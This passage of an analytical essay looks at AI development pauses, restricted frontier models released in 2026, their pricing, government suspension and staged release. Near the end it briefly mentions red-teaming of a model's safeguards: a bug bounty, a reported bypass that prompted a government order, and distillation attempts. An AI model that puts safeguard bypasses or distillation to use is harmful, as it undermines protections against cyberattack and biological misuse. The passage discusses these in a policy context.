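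He answers that there are no good examples, and he expects AI progress after a pause to resume at a similar or slower rate. He offers some tentative explanations. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, biologists ended a 1974 ban on recombinant DNA experiments after a year but replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back. And because AI developers buy so many of the chips, a ban on AI progress would probably slow chip progress too.

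Several readers were unconvinced by the AI Impacts study. One wrote to AI Impacts that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on computing power, which will get cheaper with or without a pause. Another argued on the forum LessWrong that nuclear power has a "design overhang", because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. That reader expected that if regulation were loosened, the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt itself, then faster.

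Warships are a third proposed example. The Washington Naval Treaty almost stopped the building of battleships between the world wars, and on one set of figures US naval tonnage then grew 5.8-fold from 1940 to 1945. Heninger found that some of those figures were wrong by about a factor of ten. He also thinks a navy's size depends mainly on the international situation. A world war is a simpler explanation for the growth than a backlog of better ship designs.

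Heninger studied pauses with outside causes, and none of his main cases involves a product that worked but cost too much. His result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen when the running costs of an expensive AI fall. His explanations mostly do not apply to that situation either, because no law has to change, a working human-level AI would attract investors even at $2,000 an hour, and developers would keep buying chips. A reader suggested studying expired patents, which are a closer comparison. When a patent on an important input expires and the input's price drops, manufacturers may suddenly be able to make much more of the final product.

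More of the study, particularly the land speed case, applies to a model that one company withholds. The rest of the AI industry would keep paying for better chips, just as the aircraft industry paid for better jet engines. But the company could reverse its decision much more easily than a legislature could repeal a law.

### Restricted models that became public in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest recent case of a restricted, expensive system leading to a cheaper public one. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations through *Project Glasswing*, its programme for protecting critical software.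 The public version, Claude Fable 5, followed two months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also began with a restricted preview.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---:|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | about 50 organisations | $25 / $125 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | public | $10 / $50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 20 partners | $5 / $30 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | $5 / $30 |
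| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | public | $8 / $40 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 is the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected users to find it at least as good in most cases. So the price of roughly this level of ability fell 2.5-fold in about two months, while access widened from some 50 organisations to everyone. At Roodman's average rate, the price would have fallen only about 1.5-fold in two months.

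Running costs may have fallen by less than the price. Anthropic had no reason to set a mass-market price for a few dozen approved customers, and it had promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Approval was probably a bigger barrier than price. A withheld model's list price is therefore a poor guide to what the public version will cost. Later releases brought smaller price cuts or none. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported no change in the base price with Fable 5.1 in September, and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a 20% cut in November.

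GPT-5.6 Sol's price stayed the same when access widened. OpenAI limited the preview at the US government's request, according to the company announcement Willison quotes. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved a wide release after further testing. The public prices listed in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) match those in the preview 13 days earlier. Three weeks after the public release, OpenAI lowered prices in the same family, cutting the mid-sized model Terra from $2.50 and $15 to $2 and $12 (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*).

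Sol also shows how a rival can undo one company's restriction. Analytics Vidhya's *GPT-5.6 Is Here* reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a security test, while using about a third as many output tokens. At list prices, Sol's output would have cost about 8% as much. This is only one benchmark. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also describes stronger protections against sensitive cybersecurity requests, so public users may not have been able to use all of Sol's ability in this area. Even so, Anthropic's restriction had kept this level of ability off the open market for only about three months.

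Fable 5 also went through a real pause. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that three days after the model's release, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. GPT-5.6 Sol was released eight days after Fable 5 returned, but a month after Fable 5 first came out.

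The restriction ended suddenly, which meets Stein-Perlman's first condition, but it did not end completely, which Heninger would have predicted. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

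The 19-day pause was too short to build up much of an overhang. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it drops by about 12% in 19 days. Sobhan also describes an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The price would drop by about 19% in 30 days. Safety reviews of this length would hardly make a release more abrupt, unless the system was already very close to parity.

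A shortage of chips can also slow a release after a company has decided to go ahead. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks. Subscribers would then have to pay separately to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to return it to their subscriptions.

### Stronger models inside the companies

AI companies may start holding models back for longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

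If training stopped, the existing models would get cheaper to run, but developers would have no stronger model to release. If developers kept training and used the results only internally, the gap between internal and public models would grow each month. A later release could then skip several steps, and businesses already running weaker agents could switch to the new model quickly.

Outsiders would have some warning. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Such a demonstration shows what a system can do but not what an hour of its work costs, so it gives little indication of when the system could replace people cheaply.

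The incentive to end a hold also grows as the running cost falls. After two years in the example, the system costs $12 an hour to run and does work worth $100 an hour. A developer that could run it on 5% of the world's hardware would give up about $210 billion a year by holding it back, assuming it could find enough buyers at close to $100 an hour. Employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profit before safety. If commercial pressure ends a hold, it will probably do so when the system is cheap to run, which is when a release would be most abrupt.

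OpenAI told Mills it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold models back even to its own disadvantage, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Mills supports that last claim by linking unreleased models to serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that holds a model back can also still use it for its own research, which could lower the running cost faster.

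### Releasing in stages

A company could avoid both a long hold and a sudden release by widening access gradually. Anthropic did this with the Mythos models, giving access first to about 50 organisations and then to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through verification programmes.

During the early stages, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which gave defenders a head start before the public could use a similar model. Anthropic also had two months to improve its safeguards. But a small release mostly informs specialists. Stein-Perlman thinks developers could get much of the benefit for safety research by sharing models with researchers, but that helping society prepare seems to require widespread deployment, although frightening demonstrations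 can partly help.

Each stage also gives more people a chance to misuse or copy the system. Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model if they look like cyberattacks, dangerous biology or attempts at distillation. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal way around these safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The government issued its order three days after the release, following a reported bypass. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

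A competitor that distilled an expensive system could sell much of the same ability for less, possibly without its safeguards. An early release could therefore shorten the period of high running costs that was supposed to provide warning.

Fable 5's safeguards stage access by subject, so they do little to slow the replacement of workers. More than 95% of sessions never trigger them, and an employer automating its bookkeeping would rarely notice them. To spread out a surge, a developer would have to limit the number of instances. If it released the system after the two-year hold with a cap of 50,000 instances and tripled the cap every six months, it would take just over two years to reach 5.5 million. A rival with a similar model and no cap could take most of the developer's customers in that time.

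The developer would give up much less revenue by starting a staged public release while the system is still expensive. At $2,000 an hour, few employers want it anyway, and the price limits mass use without any cap. The developer would still have to vet users in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, where a high price gives less protection.
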